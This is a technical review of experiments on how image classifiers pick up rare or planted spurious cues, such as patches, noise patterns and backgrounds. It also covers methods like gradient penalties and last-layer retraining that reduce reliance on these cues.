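Suppose the training set has 10,000 photographs of ten kinds of road sign, 1,000 of each. The experimenter chooses a patch, such as a small yellow square, and a target label, such as "stop sign". The experimenter also chooses how many images carry the patch and what fraction of those have the target label. If the square is on 50 stop signs and nothing else, it is rare but perfectly reliable. Adding it to five speed limit signs as well would lower its reliability to 91%. The experimenter can put the square in the same corner every time, place it at random, or vary its position according to the label.

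The experimenter then trains one network on the altered images and a control network on the originals. A bright square that never occurred in training can disturb any network, and the control shows how much of the disturbance is unrelated to the planted association. Three kinds of test follow.

| Test images | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Stop signs without the square | How well the network has learned the sign itself |
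| Other signs with the square added | Whether the square can override the sign |
| Other signs with the square in a new place | Whether the response depends on where the square is |

High accuracy on images without the square does not show that the network ignores the square. If only 50 of the 1,000 stop signs carried it, the network could have learned the sign's appearance from the other 950. Testing on images without a patch is more informative when every training image carried a patch that predicted its label, because the network could then have learned the patches and ignored the signs.

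A direct way to measure the network's reliance on the yellow square is to add it to a photograph of a speed limit sign and compare the outputs with and without it. Moving the square needs more care because it may hide part of the sign in its new place. A grey square in the same spot shows how much of the change in output comes from covering the sign. If the network still responds to the yellow square after the move, it tolerates changes in the square's position and still relies on content unrelated to the label.

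### How few altered images are enough

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, varied the number of altered images. They used three standard collections with ten categories each: MNIST (handwritten digits, 60,000 training images), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing, 60,000) and CIFAR-10 (50,000). The target category was one of the first two in each collection, so zeros or ones in MNIST, T-shirts or trousers in Fashion-MNIST, and aeroplanes or cars in CIFAR-10. They altered between zero and 5,000 images of the target category in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and between zero and 1,000 in CIFAR-10, and trained five networks for each setting.

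Yang and colleagues used seven patterns. Three were small patches of increasing strength. Three were random noise spread over the whole image, with pixel values from 0 up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The researchers generated each noise pattern once and added it to every altered image, so it was as repeatable as a patch. The seventh resembled the main feature of the digit 1. They laid it over zeros to see whether a network would learn a cue that normally indicates a different label.

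Their measure of reliance is the spurious score. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the network gives to the target label for a test image *x*, and let *x*′ be the same image with the pattern added. The score is the share of test images for which

*p*(*x*′) − *p*(*x*) > 1/(number of categories).

With ten categories, the threshold is a rise of 10 percentage points. A picture of a shirt whose probability of being trousers rises from 2% to 15% counts, even though the label probably stays "shirt". A picture of trousers that goes from 95% to 100% does not count, because there was no room for a larger rise. Even a network that follows the pattern completely will therefore score somewhat below 100%.

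With the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly when the number of altered images went from zero to three, in all three collections and for both target labels. In some cases a single altered image among 60,000 was enough. Networks also learned to treat the stroke resembling a 1 as a sign of a zero. In one network trained on MNIST with a patch in the top left corner, Yang and colleagues found that the weights attached to the corner pixels were negligible without altered images and grew with the number of altered images.

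It took more altered training images to change the predicted labels than to change the probabilities. When Yang and colleagues added the pattern to every test image outside the target category, accuracy began to fall markedly once around 10 to 100 training images had been altered. The strongest noise pattern lowered accuracy even for networks trained without it, an effect that a control is meant to detect.

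Accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed. Across all the networks, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST and between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST varied more, from 85.9% to 90.3%, with an average of 89.0%. A developer who ran only the usual test could not tell that the network had learned the pattern, because a cue present in three of 60,000 images has almost no effect on average accuracy.

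### Small patches and spread-out patterns

Noise over the whole image generally produced higher scores than small patches. Yang and colleagues suggest that networks learn dispersed patterns more easily, but the noise patterns also changed the images more. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between an image and its altered copy (the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values) was 4.34 for the strongest small patch and 7.72 for the weakest noise. The correlation between this distance and the average spurious score was 0.91 on MNIST, 0.84 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.98 on CIFAR-10. Each correlation is based on only seven patterns, so it is difficult to tell whether the spread of the pattern or the size of the change raised the scores.

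The type of network mattered too. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, fully connected networks learned the strongest small patch from fewer than 100 altered images, and a convolutional network needed somewhat more. On CIFAR-10, neither VGG-16 nor several ResNets, another common family of convolutional networks, learned the small patch, so the CIFAR-10 result comes from the spread-out patterns. Size does not explain the differences between networks. VGG-16 has about 134 million weights and the smallest ResNet about 270,000, yet VGG-16 was slightly less affected by altered images.

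Yang and colleagues guessed that networks whose answers depend on a few pixels would also learn small patches more easily. Their own check suggests the opposite. When they blanked half of the non-zero pixels in MNIST digits, the fully connected networks, which had learned small patches most easily, still gave the right digit an average probability of about 90%, more than the convolutional network did.

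### Why so few can suffice

A simple linear model accounts for part of the result. It has two categories, with outputs of +1 and −1, and a share γ of the images in the target category carries the patch. Let *P* be the squared size of the patch and *N* the variance of ordinary images in the pixels that the patch occupies. Let λ be the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. When γ is small, the equations that Yang and colleagues set up imply that adding the patch raises the output by approximately

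*C* · (γ*P*/2) / (*N* + λ + γ*P*/2),

where *C* lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the object itself separates the categories more clearly.

The rise reaches half its maximum at γ = 2(*N* + λ)/*P*. In the corner of an MNIST image almost every pixel is always black, so *N* is close to zero and a bright patch there stands out sharply. If *P* is 1,000 times *N* and there is no weight decay, the halfway point is γ = 0.2%, or about 12 of the roughly 6,000 zeros in MNIST. Beyond that point, each additional altered image adds less. Yang and colleagues present the model as a source of ideas and do not claim that it carries over to neural networks, but they observed the same sudden onset in their experiments.

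The formula also suggests two remedies. Adding random noise to the training images raises *N*, and weight decay raises λ, so both make the patch stand out less. But both also raise *C*, because they make the object harder to use, so the net benefit depends on the setting. In the experiments, a suitable amount of either lowered the spurious score and raised accuracy on test images with the pattern, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Neither removed the association completely. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each adjustment to the weights, did not reduce the association without lowering accuracy.

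Removing the altered images afterwards did not help. Yang and colleagues continued training for as long again on the remaining images, and the scores barely changed. This is probably because training on images without the pattern rarely penalises a network for responding to it. The network can correctly classify a clean photograph of a lorry even if its weights would make it label the same photograph an aeroplane once the pattern was added.

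### Shifting the images does not remove the cue

For CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues used data augmentation. Each time an image came up in training, they added a four-pixel border, cut out a random piece of the original size and mirrored it half of the time. The networks learned the planted pattern even though it moved by up to four pixels in each direction and sometimes appeared reversed.

Shifting an image changes where things are but not how often they occur together. A shifted copy still contains both the aeroplane and the pattern, and it keeps the label "aeroplane". Shifting can therefore teach a network that location is unimportant, but not which of the things in the image make the label true. As an extreme case, a program that answers "stop sign" whenever it finds a yellow square anywhere in the picture is perfectly invariant to position but relies only on irrelevant content.

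The CIFAR-10 networks were some way from this extreme. A four-pixel shift is an eighth of the image's width, and the patterns they learned covered the whole image. The test also put the pattern back in its standard place, so it does not show how the networks would have responded to larger shifts. But because the networks still relied on incidental content after a common method had built in some tolerance to position, the claims about position and surroundings need separate tests.

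### When the patch reveals every label

In the experiments described so far, most training images had no patch, so the network had to learn the object as well. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, gave every training image a cue that was enough to identify its label. Their dataset, shiftMNIST, has two versions. In the first, the location of a single bright pixel on the left border of each training image encodes the digit, and the test images lack this pixel. In the second, each digit has its own type of background texture during training, and the test images have randomly assigned textures.

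In the first version, a pixel is present whatever the digit, so a program that ignored the pixel's position could not read the code. Position is also necessary in an experiment with cats and dogs, where only the patch's row predicts the class. In both cases the cue is the position of incidental content, whereas in the CIFAR-10 experiments it was the content itself.

Training error was 0.53% or less for every network. The invertible network is related to i-RevNet. The error rates on the altered test images, in per cent, were as follows:

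| Network and training | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary training | 73.8 | 87.8 |
| Invertible network, ordinary training | 57.1 | 73.7 |
| Invertible network, modified training | 34.7 | 60.0 |

Random guessing among ten digits gives an error of 90%, so the ResNet in the last column had learned almost nothing usable about the digits. In the first version, removing one pixel caused errors on nearly three quarters of the images, although a person would barely notice the change.

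Jacobsen and colleagues describe this as a failure of too much invariance. The usual complaint about a network is that its answer changes when something irrelevant changes. In shiftMNIST the answer also fails to change when something relevant does. One could replace a 3 with an 8, keep the pixel where it was, and a network that reads only the pixel would still output "3". Formally, let *F*(*x*) be the network's scores for an image and *o*(*x*) the label a person would give. Invariance is excessive where there are two images with

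*F*(*x*\*) = *F*(*x*) but *o*(*x*\*) ≠ *o*(*x*).

The invertible network makes such pairs easy to construct without any planted cue. Its last layer outputs as many numbers as the image has pixel values. Classification uses only the first few, which are the scores, one for each label. Running the network backwards on the scores from a photograph of one object and the remaining numbers from a photograph of another produces an image that looks like the second photograph but gets exactly the same scores as the first. This worked on MNIST and on ImageNet, where all 1,000 probabilities stayed the same. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to VGG-19's 28.7%. An approximate version of the method also worked on an ordinary ResNet.

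A camera would not produce images like these on its own, and a network can have many such blind spots and still do well on real photographs. But the images do show why "more invariance" is a poor general aim. A classifier can fail because it ignores the object, and the output alone does not show whether ignoring something was helpful or harmful.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the standard training objective, which rewards scores that predict the label and then stops. Write *s* for the scores, *r* for the remaining numbers and *y* for the label. Because the network loses nothing,

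*I*(*y*;*x*) = *I*(*y*;*s*) + *I*(*y*;*r*|*s*).

Once the pixel alone makes *s* a perfect guide to the label, the second term is zero in training, and learning the shape of the digit brings no further reward. Their modified objective adds a second classifier that tries to read the label from *r*:

minimise over the network, maximise over the second classifier: −log *p*ₛ(*y*) + log *p*ᵣ(*y*),

where *p*ₛ(*y*) and *p*ᵣ(*y*) are the probabilities that the scores and the second classifier give to the correct label. If the digit's shape is in *r*, the second classifier finds the label there and the penalty rises. The network cannot discard the shape, because it is invertible, so it comes under pressure to use it in the scores.

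Jacobsen and colleagues' modified objective lowered their invertible network's error by 22 points with the pixel removed and by 14 with the textures shuffled. The improvement of up to 38 points that they report is relative to a ResNet. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about the shift, perfectly successful training would preserve all the information about the label. An error of 34.7% suggests that training fell well short of that.

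Hardening a network against small changes can also make it ignore too much. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a search for the image of a different class that is nearest to a given MNIST digit, after transformations that preserve the digit's meaning. Networks trained to keep their answer under any small change were more vulnerable to these images than ordinary networks. They gave the old label to pictures that people now saw as a different digit, so the size limit that defines a "small change" did not reliably separate irrelevant changes from relevant ones.

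### A single pixel, and how people compare

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, tested whether convolutional networks prefer to recognise objects by shape, as people tend to. They added a cue to CIFAR-10 photographs, such as a noise-like mask or one predictive pixel among 50,176. The networks showed no preference for shape and relied on whichever feature best predicted the label, even when that feature was a single pixel.

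This appears to conflict with the results of Yang and colleagues, whose ResNets and VGG-16 failed to learn a small patch. The number of images carrying the cue may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues altered at most 1,000 of 50,000 images, all from one category, and the network could already recognise most images in that category by their appearance. A pixel that is informative throughout training is far more useful for classification. In an earlier paper, *Adding biological constraints to CNNs makes image classification more human-like and robust* (Malhotra, Evans and Bowers, 2019), the same group reports that standard convolutional networks are liable to learn fine-grained, idiosyncratic features of this sort whenever those features predict the class.

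*Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) compared how people and convolutional networks learn to recognise novel objects. The networks followed the statistics of the training set, while people were strongly constrained by their existing biases. This difference remained when the researchers first trained a network to favour shape and then froze its convolutional layers, so that only the later layers could adapt to the new objects.

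When a pixel and a shape both predict the label perfectly in a training set, the training set doesn't show which one will continue to do so. The comparison is therefore not evidence that networks draw the wrong conclusion from their data, though it is sometimes read that way. A person who ignores the pixel is using knowledge from outside the experiment, that an object's identity seldom depends on one bright dot. A network without that knowledge needs another source of it, such as more varied images or an explicit instruction about which pixels to ignore.

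### Telling the network which pixels to ignore

Several training methods give such an instruction by attaching a mask to each training image that marks the irrelevant region. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, compared two families. One, which goes back to work by Ross and colleagues in 2017, adds a penalty on the gradient of the output with respect to the masked pixels. The gradient measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly, so the penalty pushes that sensitivity towards zero. The other family alters the masked pixels during training and requires the right answer anyway. In its strictest form, the training objective is

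error on *x* + α · (largest error on *x* + ε*m*),

where *m* is 1 in the masked region and 0 elsewhere, ε is an alteration within a set size limit, and α is the weight of the second term. A search procedure looks for the worst ε.

The gradient penalty covers only tiny changes around each training image, whereas the test makes a large one, such as turning a red patch blue. The network's output can be flat around every image with a red patch and every image with a blue patch, yet still differ between the two colours. Heo and colleagues show this with points in a plane, where the boundary between two classes runs in the right direction at each training point but curves in between. Heavily smoothing the whole network fixes this but can make the network worse at recognising the object.

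They tested the methods on a version of decoy-MNIST in which each image shows a digit beside a coloured area, the decoy, whose colour reveals the label. The two halves swap sides at random, so a network can use the decoy only if it copes with both positions. In the test images, the colour instead matches a different, randomly chosen digit. They also used photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive, where the patches were not planted. About half of the 19,372 photographs of non-cancerous lesions already had a colourful patch beside the lesion, and none of the 2,282 photographs of cancerous lesions did. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

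| Training | Decoy-MNIST, average | Decoy-MNIST, worst digit | Non-cancerous, no patch | Non-cancerous, patch | Cancerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 | 10.5 | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 46.2 | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 |
| Worst-case alterations | 67.6 | 51.4 | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 |
| Both | 96.9 | 95.8 | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 |

On decoy-MNIST, a network given ordinary training learned the colour on whichever side it appeared, and did little better than guessing once the colour became misleading. This is another network that copes with changes in a cue's position but still depends on the cue. The combined method recovered almost all of the accuracy. The methods had to be combined because the decoy fills half of the image and every pixel in it gives away the label.

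Heo and colleagues illustrate the problem of size with a linear model that has *D* irrelevant features, each equal to the answer, and one relevant feature equal to the answer plus noise with variance 1/*K*. If training adds random noise to the irrelevant features to make them useless, together they still receive a share *D*/(*D* + *K*) of the weight, because averaging many noisy copies recovers the answer. With *K* = 10, the share is 9% for one irrelevant feature and 97.5% for 390. On the original decoy-MNIST, whose decoy is much smaller, all the methods that earlier researchers tried did about equally well.

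The results for skin lesions are less favourable. Networks trained in the ordinary way had learned to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless, so they tended to classify lesions without a patch as cancerous. Penalising the patch with the combined method raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but it also raised the share of cancers missed from 20.4% to 29.6%. The gradient penalty alone raised that share to 36.8%, although this figure varied a lot between runs. With harmless and cancerous lesions weighted equally, accuracy on lesions without a patch was 67.8% under ordinary training and 70.0% under the combined method. Penalising the patch therefore mostly replaced false alarms with missed cancers, and the networks became at most slightly better at telling lesions apart by their appearance.

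The networks also still relied on the patch. When Heo and colleagues covered it with the average colour of the image, accuracy on those lesions fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with worst-case alterations, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for a related method combined with the gradient penalty. Both figures varied widely between runs, and the filled-in area may itself have affected accuracy.

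Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on where the classifier will be used. The patch is informative in a clinic that uses patches the way the archive does, but it could cause the classifier to miss a cancer in a clinic that puts them on all lesions. Masking the patch reflects a judgement about which setting to expect, but it does not give the network the information about lesions that it lacks.

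### From a patch to a crowd

The experimenter decides exactly which images contain a planted patch. Repeated training runs show how much two networks differ by chance, so any further difference between the network and its control must come from the patch. A crowd that was already in the photograph can't be controlled this way, because editing it out may change other things as well.

However, a patch is much simpler than a crowd. It has the same pixels every time, while crowds differ in size, clothing, distance and light. A network must learn to recognise crowds in general before it can use them as a cue, and one or three examples are unlikely to be enough. In the linear model above, a crowd corresponds to a large *N*. Experimenters also choose at random which images receive the patch, whereas real crowds may stand in front of the sign or gather where signs are larger. Results with patches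 therefore probably overstate how quickly networks pick up natural cues.

Yang and colleagues tested this with NICO++, a collection of photographs labelled by object and by context, such as autumn, grass or dim light. They took a ResNet trained on ImageNet. From the new training images they removed every photograph in one context, then put back a few that showed a single kind of object. They counted how many other objects in that context the network mistook for that kind. Ten photographs had a significant effect in five of nine trials. With dim light or grass as the context, 100 photographs had an effect in every trial. So pretraining on a large collection did not prevent the network from learning natural cues from very few examples, although the effect was less uniform than with noise patterns. They also cite a case reported by Leino and Fredrikson, in which one training photograph of Tony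 Blair against a pink background led a classifier to raise the probability of "Tony Blair" for any picture with a pink background.

All these networks date from 2018 to 2023 and were trained on datasets that are small by current standards. None was a vision-language model, which is trained on images paired with text and can take instructions in words. The training data for such a model includes far more objects outside their usual surroundings, but it could also include far more coincidences. The figure of one to three images comes from small networks trained from scratch on particular datasets, and a new experiment would be needed to test whether it holds for larger models.

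A negative result for one planted cue may also not hold for others. If Yang and colleagues had tried only the small patches on CIFAR-10, they would have wrongly concluded that ResNets don't learn rare planted cues, as the noise patterns show. Even for the same network, the result can change with the patch's position or strength. Training a network to ignore a particular patch has the same limit, because the network may rely on another cue that the mask doesn't cover, much as reliance shifted between cues in Khani and Liang's lipstick task.

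## What networks learn about the object when a patch predicts the label

A network that relies on a planted patch may also have learned what the object looks like. If so, developers may only need to change how much weight each cue gets; otherwise, they have to retrain the network on different images. Whether the network learns the object depends on how much the patch weakens the training signal from it.

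### How cues compete during training

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much the change would reduce the error. With cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers, each image's contribution is multiplied by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. An untrained network with two labels gives each about 50%, so the factor is about 0.5 for every image. Once the network is 99% sure that a photograph shows a stop sign, the factor for that photograph is 0.01, whichever cue made the network sure. If the cue was a yellow square, the photograph has little further effect on how the network responds to the octagon.

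Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, used the term gradient starvation for this effect, in which the most frequent features in a dataset prevent a network from learning rarer ones that are equally informative. They also analysed a small network under the strong assumption that all images in a class are identical. The time the network needs to reach a given confidence is then inversely proportional to the product of the class's frequency and the size of its input. If one class is three times as common as another and its inputs are twice as large, the network reaches that confidence in about a sixth of the time.

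*Gradient Starvation* (2020) studies two cues that occur in the same images. One cue starves the other if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens when the two are coupled in training and the first is stronger, for two-label tasks and very wide networks that behave almost like linear models. In an example with points in a plane, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could barely separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not make it use the vertical coordinate again. A penalty on large outputs did, because it limited the response to the dominant cue.

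The paper lists excessive invariance, the failure Jacobsen and colleagues described, as one consequence of starvation. But it also points out that starvation can help. If the dominant cue is just as reliable in new images, a network that never learns the weaker cues cannot overfit to them.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel calculate in *Complexity Matters* how much of the signal is left. Suppose that a cue agrees with the label in a share λ of the training images, and that the network has learned to use this cue as well as possible and nothing else. It then gives probability λ to the label that the cue indicates. Images where the cue is right make up a share λ and each count with a factor of 1 − λ. Images where it is wrong make up a share 1 − λ and each count with a factor of λ. The total is 2λ(1 − λ), compared with 0.5 if there were no cue, so the gradient for the object shrinks to

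4λ(1 − λ)

of its original size.

| Cue agrees with label | Gradient left for the object |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% |

When the cue matches the label in 95% of images, half of the remaining gradient comes from the 5% where it is wrong. At 100% there are no such images and no gradient remains, which fits the near-total failure on shiftMNIST, where every training image carried a perfect cue. Yang and colleagues studied the other extreme, where patches are rare. A patch on three of 60,000 images leaves the gradient from the others intact, so the network can learn both the patch and the object.

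### A cue that consists only of position

Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, tested whether making a cue harder to learn improves what a network learns about the object. They used the 32×32-pixel images of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 and generated a single row of 32 random values. They added this row to a share *p* of the training images, at a fixed height in the upper half for cats and a fixed height in the lower half for dogs. Since the row was identical for both animals, only its position predicted the class.

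They trained a small convolutional network, ResNet20, in three ways:

- With a fixed position, the network saw only the central 28 by 28 pixels of each image.
- With random crops, it saw a different 28 by 28 piece in each pass through the data, so the row and the animal moved together.
- With row shifts, the row alone moved up or down by at most two pixels in each pass, and the network again saw the central piece. All other pixels were the same as with a fixed position.

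The test images had no row, so accuracy measures how well the network had learned to tell the animals apart. Measuring the network's reliance on the row would require adding it to test images, as Yang and colleagues did for their spurious score.

Random crops and row shifts spread the row over the same five heights. Heights in the table start at 0 at the top of the cropped image.

| Original rows (cat, dog) | Cat rows after shifting | Dog rows after shifting | Test accuracy |
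|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 22 | 5 to 9 | 18 to 22 | Shifting can raise it |
| 12, 19 | 8 to 12 | 15 to 19 | Shifting can raise it |
| 15, 16 | 11 to 15 | 12 to 16 | With shifting, about the same for almost every *p* |

With rows 15 and 16, the shifts nearly eliminate the cue. Only height 11 is unique to cats and only height 16 to dogs, so a rule based on the row's height would be right just 60% of the time. Unsurprisingly, accuracy hardly depended on how many images contained the row.

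The other two pairs are more informative. Shifting the row improved accuracy, even though the row still always appeared in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs, so its position predicted the class perfectly. The animals and their places were the same as with a fixed row, so the network could not have gained by learning that an animal's position is irrelevant. Shen and colleagues conclude that shifting made the cue harder to learn, so more of the gradient went towards learning the animals' features. Random crops could raise accuracy further, which they attribute to those features also appearing in more places.

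A classifier that ignored the row's position both in the frame and relative to the animal could not have used this cue, but one that ignored only its position in the frame could have. A random crop moves the whole image, so a row that crosses a cat's ears still crosses them afterwards. A network could therefore give the same answer for every crop and still distinguish a row across the ears from one across the paws.

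The result also suggests that pooling does not always rule out shortcuts based on location. ResNet20 averages its final map over all locations, which would remove information about the row's position in the image if the earlier layers were exactly equivariant. But such networks usually pad the image with zeros and skip some locations as they shrink the map. Responses near an edge can therefore differ from those elsewhere, and this difference can remain after averaging.

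### When a network never learns a rare view

Shen and colleagues also prove that competition can stop a network from learning a genuine feature of the object. If most cows in the training photographs face right, the network may learn what a right-facing cow looks like and memorise the few left-facing ones by accidental details of each photograph. Adding a mirrored copy of each photograph would make both views equally common.

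In the mathematical version, an image is a set of patches. One patch contains one of *K* views of the object, and view *k* appears in a fraction ρₖ of the *n* training images. Another patch contains random noise of strength σ, which differs between images and so can identify each one. The network compares each patch with a set of filters and adds up the responses. While the match between a patch and a filter is weak, the response grows as the *q*-th power of the match, where *q* is at least 3.

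Let *g* be the match between a filter and view *k*, and σ₀ its small initial size. Early in training, *g* grows at a rate of about ρₖ*g*^(*q*−1), so the network needs a time of about

1 / (ρₖσ₀^(*q*−2))

to learn the view. To memorise a single image by its noise, it needs about

*n* / (σ^*q* · σ₀^(*q*−2)),

because one image supplies only 1/*n* of the gradient but strong noise has a large effect. Memorising is faster when

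*n*ρₖ ≪ σ^*q*.

The left side is the number of training images that show the view. With *q* = 3 and σ = 5, the right side is 125, so the network would tend to learn a view with several thousand images and memorise one with ten. The condition compares only orders of magnitude, so 125 is not an exact cut-off.

The first theorem assumes that one view is common and that all the others are rare in this sense. Gradient descent then reaches a point where the network classifies every training image correctly but has learned none of the rare views. On new images that show a rare view, it is wrong almost half the time. If the rare views together make up half of all images, the overall error rate is therefore at least about 25%. In the second theorem, data augmentation turns each training image into *K* versions, one for each view. Each view then occurs *n* times, the network learns all of them, and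 the error on new images is close to zero.

"Never" here means before the network first fits all the training images. Shen and colleagues do not rule out that longer training would teach it the rare views, but they expect the gradients to remain small after that point. The proofs also assume a two-layer network with few filters, views that do not overlap mathematically, far more dimensions per patch than the square of the number of images, and augmentation that swaps the views exactly.

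The theorems concern noise that differs between images, and Shen and colleagues only sketch the extension to a shared spurious cue. In the sketch, the network's response to the cue grows in proportion to the difference in how often the two classes contain it. This difference is zero for the row of random pixels, which appears equally often in images of cats and dogs. The network in the theorems adds up its responses to patches regardless of their position, so it could not use the row's position. It still memorises noise and misses the rare views, so ignoring position does not guarantee that a network learns the object.

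In another experiment, the views were different positions of the same feature. Each input was a strip of 15 pixels in which one pixel indicated the label and the rest were noise. Shen and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on a set in which the informative pixel appeared equally often in each position, then added examples that all had it in the same position. Unless the noise was very strong, the larger set gave the same or lower accuracy on a balanced test. The network's final layer had separate weights for different locations, so the extra examples helped little with the other positions and could even hinder learning at them.

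Data augmentation can also help without making a network invariant. When Shen and colleagues replaced up to half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with altered copies of the remaining images, at most one copy per image, accuracy was nearly as high as with the full set. They think a network is unlikely to learn an invariance from so few copies. A copy that shows a cat's ear in a slightly different place may instead give the network another chance to learn the ear.

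### How simple and how strong the cue is

Qiu and colleagues varied the simplicity and strength of a cue separately. Their inputs were strings of +1s and −1s instead of pictures. In one version, the label was the product of ten particular entries, and the spurious cue was the product of four others, which agreed with the label in 90% of the examples. Such a product is hard to learn because changing any one entry reverses its sign, and products of more entries are harder still. In a second version, a network could learn each feature in steps, from one entry to two to three. The researchers trained a network with 100 hidden units on a continuous supply of new examples and measured how long it took to learn the intended feature.

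Networks took longer to learn the intended feature when the cue was simpler or stronger, and even a cue almost as complex as that feature slowed learning considerably. Cue strength made little difference up to a threshold, after which the delay rose abruptly. When the cue agreed with the label in 99% of examples, the network still eventually learned the intended feature perfectly. With a limited number of examples, however, the delay led to poorer results on examples where the cue was wrong.

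A condition in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines the two factors. In a nearly linear model, the network learns the cue faster at first if

β*ˢ*(2α − 1) > β*ᶜ*,

where β*ˢ* and β*ᶜ* are the strengths of the cue and the intended feature in the input, and α is the rate at which the cue agrees with the label. At 90% agreement, the cue has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the intended feature. At 60%, it has to be more than five times as strong.

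Qiu and colleagues found that separate groups of hidden units came to respond to the cue and to the intended feature. The cue's group persisted when agreement was high but shrank when it was only about 60%. In the stepwise version, the network learned both features at the same time. This is a problem for methods such as Just Train Twice, which assume that the cue misleads on the examples a briefly trained network gets wrong. In that version, such methods identified the misleading examples poorly, and giving extra weight in training to the examples they picked did not improve the worst results.

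LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed the whole training of a two-layer network mathematically. The label depends on whether two entries of the input are equal, and a third entry is the spurious cue. They prove that the network's response to the cue grows exponentially and then suppresses learning of the pair. If the share of examples where the cue is wrong becomes small enough as the inputs get longer, accuracy on those examples approaches zero, even with enough data to learn the pair if there were no cue. When they kept that share constant and large enough in simulations, some units began to learn the pair after about 500 steps, while others kept responding to the cue. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' result at 99%, where exceptions remained common enough for the network to learn from them eventually.

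The training method also affects how much a network uses each feature. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that on the same kind of data, a network trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, used the intended feature more and the cue less than one trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The division of units into two groups is also not always stable. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), a single large update could undo a unit's growing use of colour as networks learned coloured digits. The paper presumes that these updates came from digits whose colour was misleading.

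### Retraining only the last layer

If a network has learned the object but relies on it too little, adjusting the weights of its final layer should be enough to correct the problem. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Their main dataset, Waterbirds, consists of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto photographs of water or land. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and the two mismatched groups contain 184 and 56 images. The table shows the lowest accuracy of any group, in per cent, after ordinary training at three levels of agreement between bird and background.

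| Background matches bird in training | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The stronger the link between bird and background, the worse the networks did on mismatched images. On images without a background, they all recognised the birds about equally well. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5% on grey but 75.2% on images with backgrounds, so keeping backgrounds out of training did not make it insensitive to them.

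These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which may be where they learned to recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on "dominoes", images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. The bottom half determined the label, and the top half agreed with it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. At 100%, the networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group because they relied entirely on the digit. A new last layer could still classify coats and dresses with high accuracy from the networks' internal representations.

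This is stronger evidence of learning than being able to recover the whole image from i-RevNet's features, because here a weighted sum of the network's existing features was enough.

To correct a trained network, they fitted the new last layer to images not used in the original training, with every combination of object and background equally common. A penalty pushed the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They repeated this on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Waterbirds and for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. In CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender. Only 1% of its training photographs showed blond men.

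| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Blond hair | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |

Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network and requires background or gender labels for every training image, reached 91.4% and 88.9% accuracy on the worst groups. So most of the failure on mismatched images came from the final-layer weights. Qiu and colleagues traced the improvement to smaller final-layer weights on units that respond to the cue, relative to the weights on units that respond to the object.

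The averages in the table weight each group by its share of the training images, so they estimate generalisation to new images from the same distribution, which fell by about four points in both tasks. The background helped to predict the label in such images, and the retrained networks used it less. The same trade-off appeared on ImageNet, where retraining the last layer on objects pasted onto random backgrounds improved accuracy on such images but slightly lowered it on the original photographs. In the originals, the background helps to predict the label.

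### When the object's features are missing or mixed

Retraining the last layer cannot supply features that the network has not learned. When the bottom half of each domino showed a car or a truck, a new last layer could tell the two apart well if the digit had agreed with the label in 99% of training images, but not if it had agreed in all of them. This fits the formula for the remaining gradient, which is small at 99% and zero at 100%, although networks trained on the coats and dresses learned some usable features even at 100%.

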